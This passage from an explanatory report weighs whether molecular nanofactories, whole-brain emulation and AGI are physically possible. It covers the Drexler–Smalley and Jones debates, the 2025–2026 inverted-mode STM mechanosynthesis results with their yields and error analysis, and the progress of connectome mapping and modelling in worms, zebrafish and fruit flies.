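Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, as solvents and random motion do in a flask. Fixed chemical groups next to the reaction site could reproduce some of the effects of a solvent. Holding molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or aim for a different product.

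In the last letter, Smalley compared making molecules react by pushing them together to making a boy and a girl fall in love the same way. Every atom in a reaction can move in several directions, so the reaction follows a path through a space of many dimensions, and a robot arm controls only a few of these dimensions. He conceded that pushing molecules together would cause some reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list".

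By this point the dispute had moved from whether mechanosynthesis could happen at all to how many reactions it could perform, which laboratories can investigate one reaction at a time. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) says that a Japanese group reported, in the same year as the debate, picking up single silicon atoms from a surface and putting them down again with a microscope tip at 78 K. The sticky-fingers problem is therefore not universal. The length of Smalley's list is a more serious problem, because a nanofactory needs enough different reactions to make all its own tools. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle calculated that nine kinds of tool tip should suffice for building diamond, but their study was theoretical, and according to Rintamaki nobody had published a direct experimental follow-up by 2024. The mechanosynthesis experiments of 2025 and 2026 also bear on how many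 reactions are possible.

Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate. Drexler showed that Smalley had argued against a machine nobody proposed, but he did not show that the list is long enough.

### Jones on surfaces, friction and seals

Smalley's objections concern how a part would be assembled, while most of Jones's concern what would happen to it after assembly. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a 2004 post on Soft Machines, Jones found no obvious errors in Drexler's book and no obvious violation of physical law. He complained that nanoscale science had since superseded some of Drexler's estimates, and that Drexler had left many vital components as "black boxes".

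A nanoscale gear is nearly all surface, and atoms at a surface often rearrange themselves because they lack neighbours on one side. In some small diamond clusters, for example, the most stable arrangement has an outer layer that resembles graphite. The software used to design gears and bearings treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Jones doubts that this rule holds for parts with strained bonds and large surfaces, and he wants quantum-mechanical calculations for specific parts.

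However, a gear can be useful without being in its most stable arrangement. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because the energy barrier between them is so high. Another critic, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, also supported Drexler's choice of material in a comment under the 2004 post, noting that hydrogen-coated diamond is one of the few materials whose surface keeps its regular pattern and has no loose bonds. His point applies to flat surfaces, so Jones's doubts about small, oddly shaped parts remain until somebody does the calculations.

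The clearest evidence against Drexler's own numbers concerns friction. Jones accepts that clean diamond surfaces should slide easily, particularly if their atomic patterns do not line up. But where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations by other researchers, the estimates were much too low, even though Drexler's method depends on using pessimistic figures. The machines would have a large area of sliding surface and run at high power, so even modest friction could heat them enough to damage their parts.

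*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Freitas and Merkle, answers an earlier form of the worry. Feynman had suggested running tiny bearings without lubricant in 1959, and Drexler had worked out in 1987 how a bearing's symmetry could keep its surfaces from locking together. These ideas deal with sticking better than with heat. The simplest remedy for heat is to slow the machine down. If drag grows in proportion to speed, as in the simplest models, a machine running at a tenth of the speed produces a hundredth as much heat per second. A nanofactory might then still be possible, but it would take much longer than Drexler calculated to make a kilogram of product.

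The motor and the seals are less developed. Drexler's electric motor depends on electrons jumping across a narrow gap, and the current changes roughly tenfold for each 0.1 nm of gap. A shift of 0.02 nm, the thermal error calculated above, would change the current by a factor of about 1.6. The factory's interior would also have to stay free of stray molecules while raw materials came in and products went out. Supporters point to the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that molecular valves can be selective. Jones replies that those pumps depend on flexibility and sometimes let the wrong molecule through, whereas a nanofactory would have to keep out water and oxygen almost perfectly.

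In a comment, Jones described his list as the report he would write if asked to referee a proposal for a $50 million development programme. He said he would reject the proposal, but give the applicants $2 million for preliminary studies and invite them back in two years.

Rintamaki partly disagrees with Jones. He finds that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with several criticisms in Jones's *Soft Machines*, including those about thermal error and mechanosynthesis. But although he wants to build these machines, he says only that the mathematics works well enough "to be interesting" and that the results may be slower or weaker than *Nanosystems* suggests. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a list of open problems by supporters, begins by saying that a great many challenges stand in the way of demonstrating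 feasibility.

### What reviewers made of Drexler's case

A 2015 Open Philanthropy review, which also appeared on GiveWell's site, found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible in principle. Most of the five specialists interviewed thought some form of it was plausible, though not necessarily all of Drexler's version. None suggested that the exchange with Smalley had settled the matter. The review was brief and did not assess the technical arguments itself. Its author had worked with Drexler at Oxford and acknowledged that the review relied heavily on Drexler's perspective.

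Two official reports reached different conclusions. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering wrote that most scientists thought a mechanical self-replicating nanorobot impossible, and repeated Smalley's objections. That judgement concerned a free-roaming robot that can make anything, including itself, so it may not apply to a fixed factory that makes a limited range of products. The US National Research Council committee of 2006, which had called for experiments, named no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. It grouped his work with Tsiolkovsky's on rockets and with present-day studies of space elevators, which are cables that would reach from the ground into orbit. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

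Drexler only sketched some parts of *Nanosystems*, and those parts remain incomplete even if, as supporters often say, nobody has found an error in the book. A full nanofactory depends on all four premises. The premise about molecular machines is secure, and the one about thermal positioning is well supported for a stiff enough machine. The premises about chemistry and working parts are still open.

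### Whole-brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's case for emulation rests mainly on three premises: the mind depends on brain activity, a computer can in principle calculate that activity, and a model can leave out the physics below some level of detail.

Anaesthetics, strokes and electrical stimulation physically change the brain, and thought, memory or awareness changes with it. This is evidence that the mind depends on the brain. Some philosophers reply that consciousness is more than physical activity, so a perfect model might feel nothing. Emulation could still be possible if they are right, because its definition does not mention consciousness. The engineering also does not depend on the philosophical question of whether an emulation would be the same person as the original.

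In the best-known challenge to computability, the physicist Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed set of rules could prove. He concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can reproduce, and later proposed that this process involves quantum effects inside neurons. His critics answer that the theorem he relied on applies to consistent systems of rules, and that nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states Penrose's proposal requires would break down in less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire.

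Computers store numbers with limited precision, but noise reduces the precision needed to represent brain quantities that vary continuously, such as voltage. If random fluctuations amount to 1% of a signal's range, about seven binary digits record everything in the signal that the brain could use. Sandberg and Bostrom also did not need every process in the brain to be computable, because they assumed that any uncomputable processes make no functional difference to its behaviour.

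The premise about detail, called scale separation, is the least secure. It holds for some systems, such as an old games console. A programmer who wants to imitate one can ignore the electrons in its chips, because its designers built the circuits to behave as simple switches. The brain had no designer, and evolution could make use of any physical effect that helped an animal survive, whatever its scale, so the brain's levels may not separate as cleanly.

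A model of only neurons and their connections would leave out several known processes. Chemicals such as dopamine spread beyond single synapses and alter how whole groups of cells respond. Lasting memories depend on changes to proteins at the synapse and on gene activation. The electric field around active neurons can shift when their neighbours fire. Even the random opening of a single ion channel, a pore in the cell membrane, can sometimes affect whether a small nerve fibre fires.

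Defenders of scale separation can point out that the brain survives a lot of disturbance. People keep their memories and personalities through fevers. Cells replace most of the proteins at a synapse within days or weeks, yet a memory can last for decades. A memory therefore can't depend on the identity or exact position of particular protein molecules and must be stored in some pattern that survives their replacement.

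That is a good argument against having to track every molecule, but it doesn't show that a model can leave out chemistry. The surviving pattern might include the number of molecules of each kind in a synapse and their chemical states. A scanner would then have to measure these quantities, and the model would need much more than a wiring diagram. In Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, tracking individual molecules takes 10²⁵ times as much computing power as tracking firing neurons and their connections. If nothing coarser than a molecular model worked, emulation would be physically possible but hopeless in practice.

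Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that only research could find the right level of detail for simulating a brain. They also explicitly assumed that scientists can understand the components at that level well enough to simulate them.

### Artificial general intelligence

The argument that AGI is physically possible has three premises: human beings have general intelligence, the human brain is a physical object, and an object need not have evolved or be made of living cells to be intelligent. If all three are right, an artificial system could have general intelligence too.

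If AGI means a system that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, the existence of people does not by itself prove that AGI is possible, because no single brain does that. A good surgeon is rarely also a good tax lawyer. But a human brain proves that a physical system can learn almost any one of these jobs. If a machine had that ability, its makers could meet the definition by copying it, training each copy in a different occupation, and treating the copies as one system.

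Philosophers have paid more attention to the claim that living cells are unnecessary. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. He accepted that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. His argument also gives little reason to doubt that AGI as defined here is possible, because the definition concerns the quality of a system's work. If the answers in Chinese are as good as a native speaker's, the system meets that part of the definition whether or not anything in it understands them.

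Arguing that AGI is possible requires weaker assumptions than arguing that brain emulation is. If engineers could emulate human brains, they could build AGI by emulating skilled people. But being able to build AGI would not imply being able to emulate brains, because an AGI can have any internal design that works and need not preserve anyone's memories.

The human brain shows that about 1.4 kg of matter running on 20 watts can produce general intelligence, but this leaves most of the practical questions open. It does not show whether silicon chips can do the same at a bearable cost, whether today's methods of training AI lead there, or how hard a suitable design is to find. Evolution found one after hundreds of millions of years of nervous systems, but that may have been luck. As the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012, any species able to ask how likely intelligence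 is to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet, even if it almost never does elsewhere. The performance of actual AI systems is better evidence on these questions than the existence of the brain.

### Possibility without a date

A successful feasibility argument can change a forecast considerably. Suppose someone gives a technology a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall forecast for 2050 is then 10%. Proof that the technology is possible would double that to 20%, and double their figure for every other year. But it would not change how long they expect development to take if the technology is possible.

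The premises about bonds, neurons and intelligence include nothing about budgets, workforces or rates of progress. *Nanosystems* discusses development time separately from the physics, in its final chapter on paths to molecular manufacturing. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, an Overcoming Bias post from about 2013, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that physical law allows full nanotechnology and judges that little in the book is likely to be very wrong. He adds that its conclusions would still hold if the technology took several more centuries of growth at current rates, or millennia of much slower growth. He guessed that engineers had come 10% to 30% of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries left.

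Others used the same physics to argue for much earlier dates. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, called a working fabricator plausible within a decade. In 2004 Jones thought this timetable highly implausible, even if all the underlying science had been ready. About ten years later, Drexler and the centre's co-founder, Chris Phoenix, told Open Philanthropy that developing a fabricator might take a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on which route to take.

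MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* argued that molecular manufacturing breaks no physical law and estimated that its products were a few decades away. It also noted that inventors knew the basic idea of the relay, a switch worked by an electric current, in the 1820s, and that the concept of a mechanical stored-program computer followed a few years later. But engineers did not build computers out of relays until about 1940.

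## What has been demonstrated in molecular nanotechnology

By December 2026 one company, CBN Nano Technologies of Ottawa, had used mechanical force to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface and attach more carbon to them. Its largest published carbon pattern contains 18 carbon atoms. Nobody has made a gear, a bearing or any other working machine part this way.

### Atom manipulation before 2025

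A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp metal tip within about a nanometre of a surface. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current falls so steeply with distance that a computer can use it to map individual atoms. In 1990 two IBM researchers used an STM tip to drag xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell out "IBM". The xenon atoms were only weakly attached to the nickel, so moving them broke no chemical bonds.

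Other groups soon broke chemical bonds, mainly by using electrons from the tip to knock hydrogen atoms off silicon. Phosphorus atoms then attach at the bare spots, and physicists have used this method to make transistors that depend on a single phosphorus atom. The method is not mechanosynthesis, because electrons supply the energy and the phosphorus arrives in gas molecules that land in random orientations.

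Mechanical force alone can also move bonded atoms. The Japanese group that picked up silicon atoms and put them back in 2003 wrote patterns at room temperature in 2008. It did this by swapping atoms between a surface and the tip of an atomic force microscope, which measures force instead of current. But experimenters usually sharpen or repair a tip by touching it to the surface, which leaves an unknown arrangement of atoms at its end, so they cannot expect the same reaction every time.

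Diamond proved even harder to work with. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes Philip Moriarty as saying in a 2005 debate that there had "not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment", since nobody had mechanically removed even one hydrogen atom from diamond. Moriarty later attempted such experiments for the Nanofactory Collaboration, but ten months of work on diamond produced only a few poorly resolved images. A damaged tip can be restored by pressing it into silicon, but diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample and back each time. The group then switched to silicon and flipped pairs of surface atoms between two positions. In 2023, Moriarty said that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

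### Inverted-mode microscopy

CBN Nano Technologies grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a post on Somewhereville, the blog of company scientist Damian Allis. Freitas and Merkle co-authored its main papers, and the Canadian government has paid for part of the work. The company has now done the kind of experiments that the US National Research Council committee recommended in 2006.

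*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes swapping the roles of tip and surface to avoid relying on a tip whose atomic structure is unknown. The moving probe is a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall, which is blunt by STM standards. Five minutes at 1,200 °C gives its summit a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, and the researchers build on this terrace. Molecules scattered on a flat piece of silicon opposite the terrace serve as the sharp tips. When the terrace passes over one of them, current flows through the molecule and produces an image of the terrace.

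The molecules all have the same known structure. Some land in the wrong orientation, but the researchers avoid these because they give poor images. To get a fresh tip, they move the probe to the next molecule, which can immediately image the same spot. They can also reheat a probe at least a dozen times and get a clean terrace each time.

The same molecules act as chemical tools. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes an early tool that presents one carbon atom bonded to two hydrogens, nearly the smallest possible carbon building block. Barrera and colleagues used a different tool to pull chosen hydrogen atoms off the terrace and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials at 4.4 K (about −269 °C).

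Their calculations explain why force is enough. The hydrogen atom's energy is about 2 electronvolts (eV) lower on the tool than on the silicon, but while the probe is farther away, a barrier of about 1.2 eV keeps the atom from crossing. Typical thermal energy at 4.4 K is about 0.0004 eV, so heat would practically never carry the atom across. Moving the probe closer shrinks the barrier until it vanishes, and the atom then crosses to the tool.

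### Placing a pair of carbon atoms

Removing atoms is only half of construction. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same kind of tool to add them. Its body is a small diamond-like cage in which a germanium atom replaces one of the carbons, and three legs bond it to the silicon below. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, with an iodine atom as a protective cap. The experiment has five steps:

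1. **Preparing the site.** Hydrogen atoms cover the terrace and keep it from reacting. Voltage pulses remove two of them, which leaves two silicon atoms with unused bonds on opposite sides of a trough in the surface.
2. **Uncapping the tool.** Away from the site, the researchers raise the voltage until the iodine comes off and exposes a highly reactive carbon atom. In the hydrogen experiments this took 3.8 to 4.5 volts.
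3. **Approaching.** They line the tool up with the middle of the trough, set the voltage to zero and switch off the automatic height control. The probe moves toward the tool and back, and they take an image. If nothing has changed, they try again 50 picometres deeper, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair.
4. **Bonding and retracting.** At a critical distance the exposed carbon bonds to one of the silicon atoms. The pair is now attached at both ends, and pulling back breaks its bond to the germanium. The free end then swings over and bonds to the other silicon atom, so that the pair bridges the trough.
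5. **Inspecting.** The probe moves to a fresh molecule, still capped, which images the result.

The images show the site before and after the reaction, and the researchers infer the events of step 4 from a simulation. Theory alone would not have guaranteed the outcome, because the calculated strengths of the carbon-germanium and carbon-silicon bonds are almost equal, at 5.200 and 5.139 eV. In the experiments, the carbon-germanium bond nearly always broke, even though its calculated strength is marginally higher.

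### Identifying the product

An STM image shows where current flows easily but not which elements are present, so they have to be identified indirectly. One clue is that the tool looks different in the images when it has a cap, when it has lost the cap and when it has transferred its carbon. Cowie and colleagues saw the same changes in repeated sequences. Barrera and colleagues found that ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon-iodine bonds, changed the tool's appearance in the same way as the voltage did.

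The new feature on the terrace also matches a simulated image of a carbon bridge, and its symmetry rules out the known surface defects and other ways a carbon pair could bond there. The best check used different starting materials. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) used electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene, a molecule with two carbon and two hydrogen atoms. This produced three new features, one of them the same bridge. Further pulses turned the features into one another but never back into acetylene, as one would expect if all three were bare carbon pairs in different positions.

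This makes the identification of the two-carbon bridge convincing, although MacLean and colleagues work for the same company and use similar simulations. The four-carbon structure is less certain. Nobody had reported it before, and its simulated image contains a dark line that the real images lack. Cowie and colleagues attribute the missing line to limited resolution.

### The yields of May 2026

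After building one bridge, Cowie and colleagues built another beside it. They then used fresh tools to add a second pair of carbon atoms to each bridge, forming new carbon-carbon bonds and making each bridge four carbons long.

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two-carbon bridge | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Second bridge beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
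| One bridge extended to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| The other bridge extended | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead of leaving its carbon there. The last step also repeatedly produced the same wrong structure, possibly because the tool or the new carbon bonded to the neighboring four-carbon bridge. If so, crowding could become a bigger problem as structures get denser, but 32 attempts are too few to establish a trend.

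The researchers also made the 18-atom pattern by placing nine two-carbon bridges in an X. The bridges stayed unchanged for days to weeks at 4 K.

Preparing the surface mattered a great deal. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper from June, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom can react. The tool left its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead. The researchers also could not reliably control the carbon pair's orientation.

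### Removing silicon atoms

Blue and colleagues then used this failure as a way to remove silicon deliberately. They replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left its carbon behind.

All 163 attempts succeeded, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. An attempt counted as a success if the tool removed silicon, even if it also dislodged a second atom, as some attempts did. In one case the researchers removed a stray atom with another tool, a first small example of error correction. They then cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms in sequence.

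The company has since placed a second kind of carbon fragment, the C2H group, which is a pair of carbon atoms with a hydrogen atom on one end. Ma (2026), a conference abstract on building quantum devices with the inverted-mode microscope, reports structures of up to eight of these groups. C2H groups are the main component of a light-emitting defect in silicon that could be used in quantum computers. A quantum device might need only a few atoms in the right places, so it is a much more realistic first product than a nanofactory.

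### Errors over a million steps

The chance that all four steps of the May sequence succeed without any repair is the product of their yields:

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

At the first step's yield, a sequence of just ten steps has only an even chance of coming out right. A machine part might take a million. For an even chance of no error in a million steps, the error rate e must satisfy

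(1 − e)^1,000,000 = 0.5, so e ≈ 0.7 / 1,000,000

That is about 7 errors in 10 million steps. The first step's error rate is 13 in 197, or 6.6%, about 100,000 times higher.

Inspection and repair could close most of this gap. If the microscope detected every failure, and every failure left the site fit for another attempt, each step could be retried. With up to six attempts per step, the chance that all six would fail is 0.066^6, about 8 in 100 million, so a million steps would all succeed more than 90% of the time. The average step would take only 1.07 attempts.

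So the present yield would be good enough if every mistake could be detected and undone. The requirement of 7 in 10 million would apply only to mistakes that can't be detected or can't be undone, and those could make up no more than about one failure in 100,000. The experiments don't come close to showing that. Eleven of the 24 failures in the May experiments were one-off structures that the researchers couldn't explain, which makes repairs hard to plan.

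Another approach is to build small parts and throw the bad ones away. If a part takes 1,000 steps and the error rate is 1 in 1,000, about 37% of parts have no errors. That error rate is only 66 times lower than the first step's. But the factory would need a machine to join the good parts, and nobody has built one. Designers could also choose products that still work with a few atoms out of place.

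### Which of Smalley's objections the results answer

In these experiments, one tool is enough to control a reaction because the surrounding atoms' bonds hold them in place, as Drexler had said they would. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that control would take more fingers than fit in the space. His "sticky fingers" objection was that a tool could not let go of its load, but in the May experiments the tool left its carbon in the intended structure in 327 of 351 attempts. The reactions also took place in a vacuum, without the water that Smalley thought was necessary for enzyme-like precision.

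His remaining objection was that only a very short list of reactions would work reliably. The company's papers and talks describe removing hydrogen and silicon, and adding two kinds of carbon fragment to silicon and, in one case, to carbon. This list is short, although it has grown quickly since 2025. Every reaction took place on silicon, so the results do not show whether the nine tools that Freitas and Merkle calculated for building diamond would work.

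### What remains undemonstrated

**Three-dimensional, diamond-like parts.** In diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four neighbours in a rigid network. The longest carbon structure so far is a chain of four atoms anchored to silicon at both ends. Chemists can make whole diamond particles a few nanometres across, and *Nanodiamonds by Molecular Design* reports a new way to tailor them. But designing a molecule that turns into a diamond particle gives less freedom to choose the shape than placing each atom would.

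The published yields for adding carbon all come from experiments at 4 K, and only the removal of silicon has worked at 77 K. According to the spring formula for thermal error, heat displaces a given tool about nine times less at 4 K than at room temperature. The experiments therefore hardly test Drexler's claim that a stiff machine could do this work at room temperature. The atom swaps of 2008 show that mechanical transfer can work at room temperature, but they used different atoms and an uncontrolled tip.

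**Speed.** Drexler's specification, which Open Philanthropy quotes, calls for more than a million operations per second from each device. At present, a single placement can take several approaches, with an image after each. Even at one minute per placement, a million placements would take almost two years. Automation should speed this up. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules.

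Making useful quantities of material would require enormous numbers of devices working at once. A microgram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^16 atoms, and one device that placed two atoms at a time, a million times per second, would need about 800 years to place them all. The company's experiments use one probe to carry out one reaction at a time. Each tool is also spent once it has given up its carbon, so the researchers move on to a fresh molecule, whereas a nanofactory would have to reload its tools.

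None of the structures built by mechanosynthesis can carry out mechanosynthesis, so the technique cannot yet help make its own equipment. Chemists make the tools in flasks, and the probes are made with the same kind of lithography and etching that chipmakers use.

### Replication and outside comment

No outside laboratory is known to have repeated the company's experiments. The three main papers list only authors affiliated with the company, which has filed patents and is seeking to commercialize the technology. Blue and colleagues keep the underlying data private as intellectual property, though academics may request it. Another group would need the tool molecules and a way to make the probes. The chemistry and the probe preparation have been published, so a well-equipped STM laboratory could attempt the experiments. Until an outside laboratory repeats them, the results belong at the third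 of the six grades of evidence, a demonstration of one component.

Surface scientists outside the company have commented little on the results. *Mechanosynthesis*, an assessment in the cryonics publication Biostasis, concludes that Smalley's two "finger" problems have become design problems in these limited systems. Cryonicists hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients, so the author had reason to welcome the results. Even so, the assessment calls the distance from a few atoms on silicon to repairing a brain "enormous" and lists independent replication among the open questions.

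Reactions in gene-h's Hacker News thread *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon* (2026) ranged from excitement to a warning that any practical use was more than a decade away. A user with the same name as the paper's co-author Jeremy Barton wrote that the basic question of whether this can be done is settled, and that the next problem is making a great many manipulators. He suggested that protein engineering and DNA origami might supply the first ones.

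### The route through DNA and proteins

Drexler originally proposed starting with proteins, and *Nanosystems* has a chapter on engineering large molecules of this kind, according to the contents list in Rintamaki's review. In DNA origami, which dates from 2006, short strands of DNA fold a long one into a planned shape. Researchers now also use computers to design proteins that fold into shapes not found in nature, work that earned David Baker a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Unlike structures built with the microscope, these molecules assemble themselves in water at ordinary temperatures, and one test tube can hold billions of copies. A DNA device has delivered a clotting agent to tumours in mice. But these structures are soft. DNA origami also typically positions its cargo only to within nanometres, whereas selecting a particular bond requires precision of about a tenth of a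 nanometre. An enzyme can be that precise, but only for reactions whose molecules fit its pocket. To lead to a nanofactory, DNA or protein machines would have to start building in stiffer materials, and nobody has yet made one that assembles a diamond-like solid to an atomic plan.

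## What has been demonstrated in brain emulation

By December 2026, researchers had complete wiring diagrams for a worm and a fruit fly, and computer models that reproduced a few of each animal's behaviours. No model reproduced everything the worm does, although the worm has only about 300 neurons. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covered about 0.2% of the brain.

### What an emulation has to reproduce

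A simulation only has to get an animal's behaviour right, while an emulation must also produce it in the way the animal's brain does. Imitating behaviour alone is likely to fail in new situations, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). For example, a diary contains far less information than its writer's brain, so a language model trained on the diary would probably make up a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

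Zanichelli and colleagues require a "minimal brain emulation" to include a whole brain, an accurate connectome and a timescale fine enough for spikes, the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. The model must also have different types of neuron, each at least as detailed as a "point neuron", which has the electrical behaviour of a cell but no shape. The full text of their report counts 90% of the neurons as a whole brain, while its website requires 95%. A model that meets all these requirements is only a candidate, and experiments have to determine how closely it matches the real brain.

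In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the project's leader, Schons (2025), sets a higher standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which must also have neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. In October 2025 Schons judged that no existing model was fully accurate.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

Building an emulation requires three abilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and turning both into a working model.

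Most large recordings use calcium imaging. Biologists alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium enters them, which happens when they fire, and film the glow through a microscope. This can follow many cells at once, but it often takes only 1 to 30 pictures per second, too few to catch every time a neuron fires.

Researchers map a dead animal's brain by fixing it with chemicals, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct it where it has merged two cells or split one.

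Modellers then connect simulated neurons according to the map. They also need recordings to set the neurons' properties and check the model's predictions. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how easily the receiving neuron fires.

### The worm

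Biologists published the wiring diagram of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986. The work took some 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. The diagram combined data from several worms and contained about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Other groups have since mapped about ten individual worms. Schons acknowledges that sceptics often ask why no one has built a convincing digital worm in the forty years since the diagram was published.

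One reason is that for most of that time biologists could not measure what the neurons were doing. They first used light to switch worm neurons on and off in 2005. Filming the neurons is also hard because they move as the worm bends and crawls. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about 150 neurons in the head, half of the nervous system. Biologists have made electrical recordings from inside only a few of the worm's neurons.

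The wiring diagram also leaves out some of the worm's signals. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act between cells with no synapse connecting them. In 2023 a group stimulated neurons with light and measured how activity spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes the anatomy did not predict, because some of them travelled outside the synapses. As of 2025, no worm model included neuropeptides. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and nobody knows how much these differences matter to a model.

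OpenWorm volunteers have been building a digital worm since 2011. Their model can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons drive the body without receiving sensory feedback from it. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese group published in 2024, adds this feedback. Its virtual worm senses its surroundings and zigzags toward an attractive chemical, using 96 simulated muscles. The group checked five of the model neurons against laboratory measurements, gave the others properties according to their function, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings. But BAAIWorm has only 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total, so it meets neither threshold for a whole brain.

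Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings of brain activity from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. If errors kept shrinking at the same rate as the group added data, predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because the networks learn patterns of activity and not the mechanism behind them.

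The work on the worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough by itself to emulate a nervous system. It is weaker evidence about larger brains, because the worm is unusual. Most of its neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on signals sent outside synapses, so it may be harder to emulate than we would expect from its size.

### The larval zebrafish

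A zebrafish larva is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons in a brain of less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. A microscope can therefore film nearly the whole brain while the fish is awake, with its head held still in a gel. The ZAPBench dataset of 2025 contains recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish over two hours, as it responds to moving patterns, flashes of light and other scenes. No other animal's brain has been recorded as completely at the level of individual cells.

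The recording is slow, however, at about one picture per second, so two hours give only some 7,000 pictures. The fastest neurons in the fish fire about a hundred times faster than calcium imaging can follow. A newer method that shows voltage directly has reached 200 pictures per second, but it covered a quarter to a third of the neurons, and the data presented so far come from only one fish.

Researchers trained a neural network on the ZAPBench zebrafish recording to predict the fish's brain activity moments later. When tested on a type of scene that was not in its training data, the network did better one step ahead than over longer periods. Adding data from two other fish did not improve its predictions.

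A much simpler model made better use of anatomy. It was based on a map of about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one fish's brainstem, in circuits that help hold the eyes in position. The model weighted each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's incoming synapses, and used earlier research to determine which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. For each group of neurons, it correctly predicted how strongly the cells respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. This supports the idea that wiring can reveal function, at least in a small circuit that does one well-understood job.

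Microscopists have also imaged entire larval brains in enough detail to see synapses, including the brain of the ZAPBench fish. In 2025 people were still correcting the tracing of that fish's neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome in about a year. The connectome would let modellers compare wiring and activity across almost the whole brain of a single vertebrate.

### The fruit fly

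In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years.

That map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, which does the work of a spinal cord in insects and contains the neurons that move the legs and wings. On 3 September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia announced that they had published a map of a male fly that includes the cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. According to Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026), it covers every neuron in the brain, both optic lobes and the cord. HHMI Janelia counts more than 166,000 neurons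 and expects the map to let scientists see every circuit that might take part in a behaviour. Previously, they had to find and test circuits one at a time.

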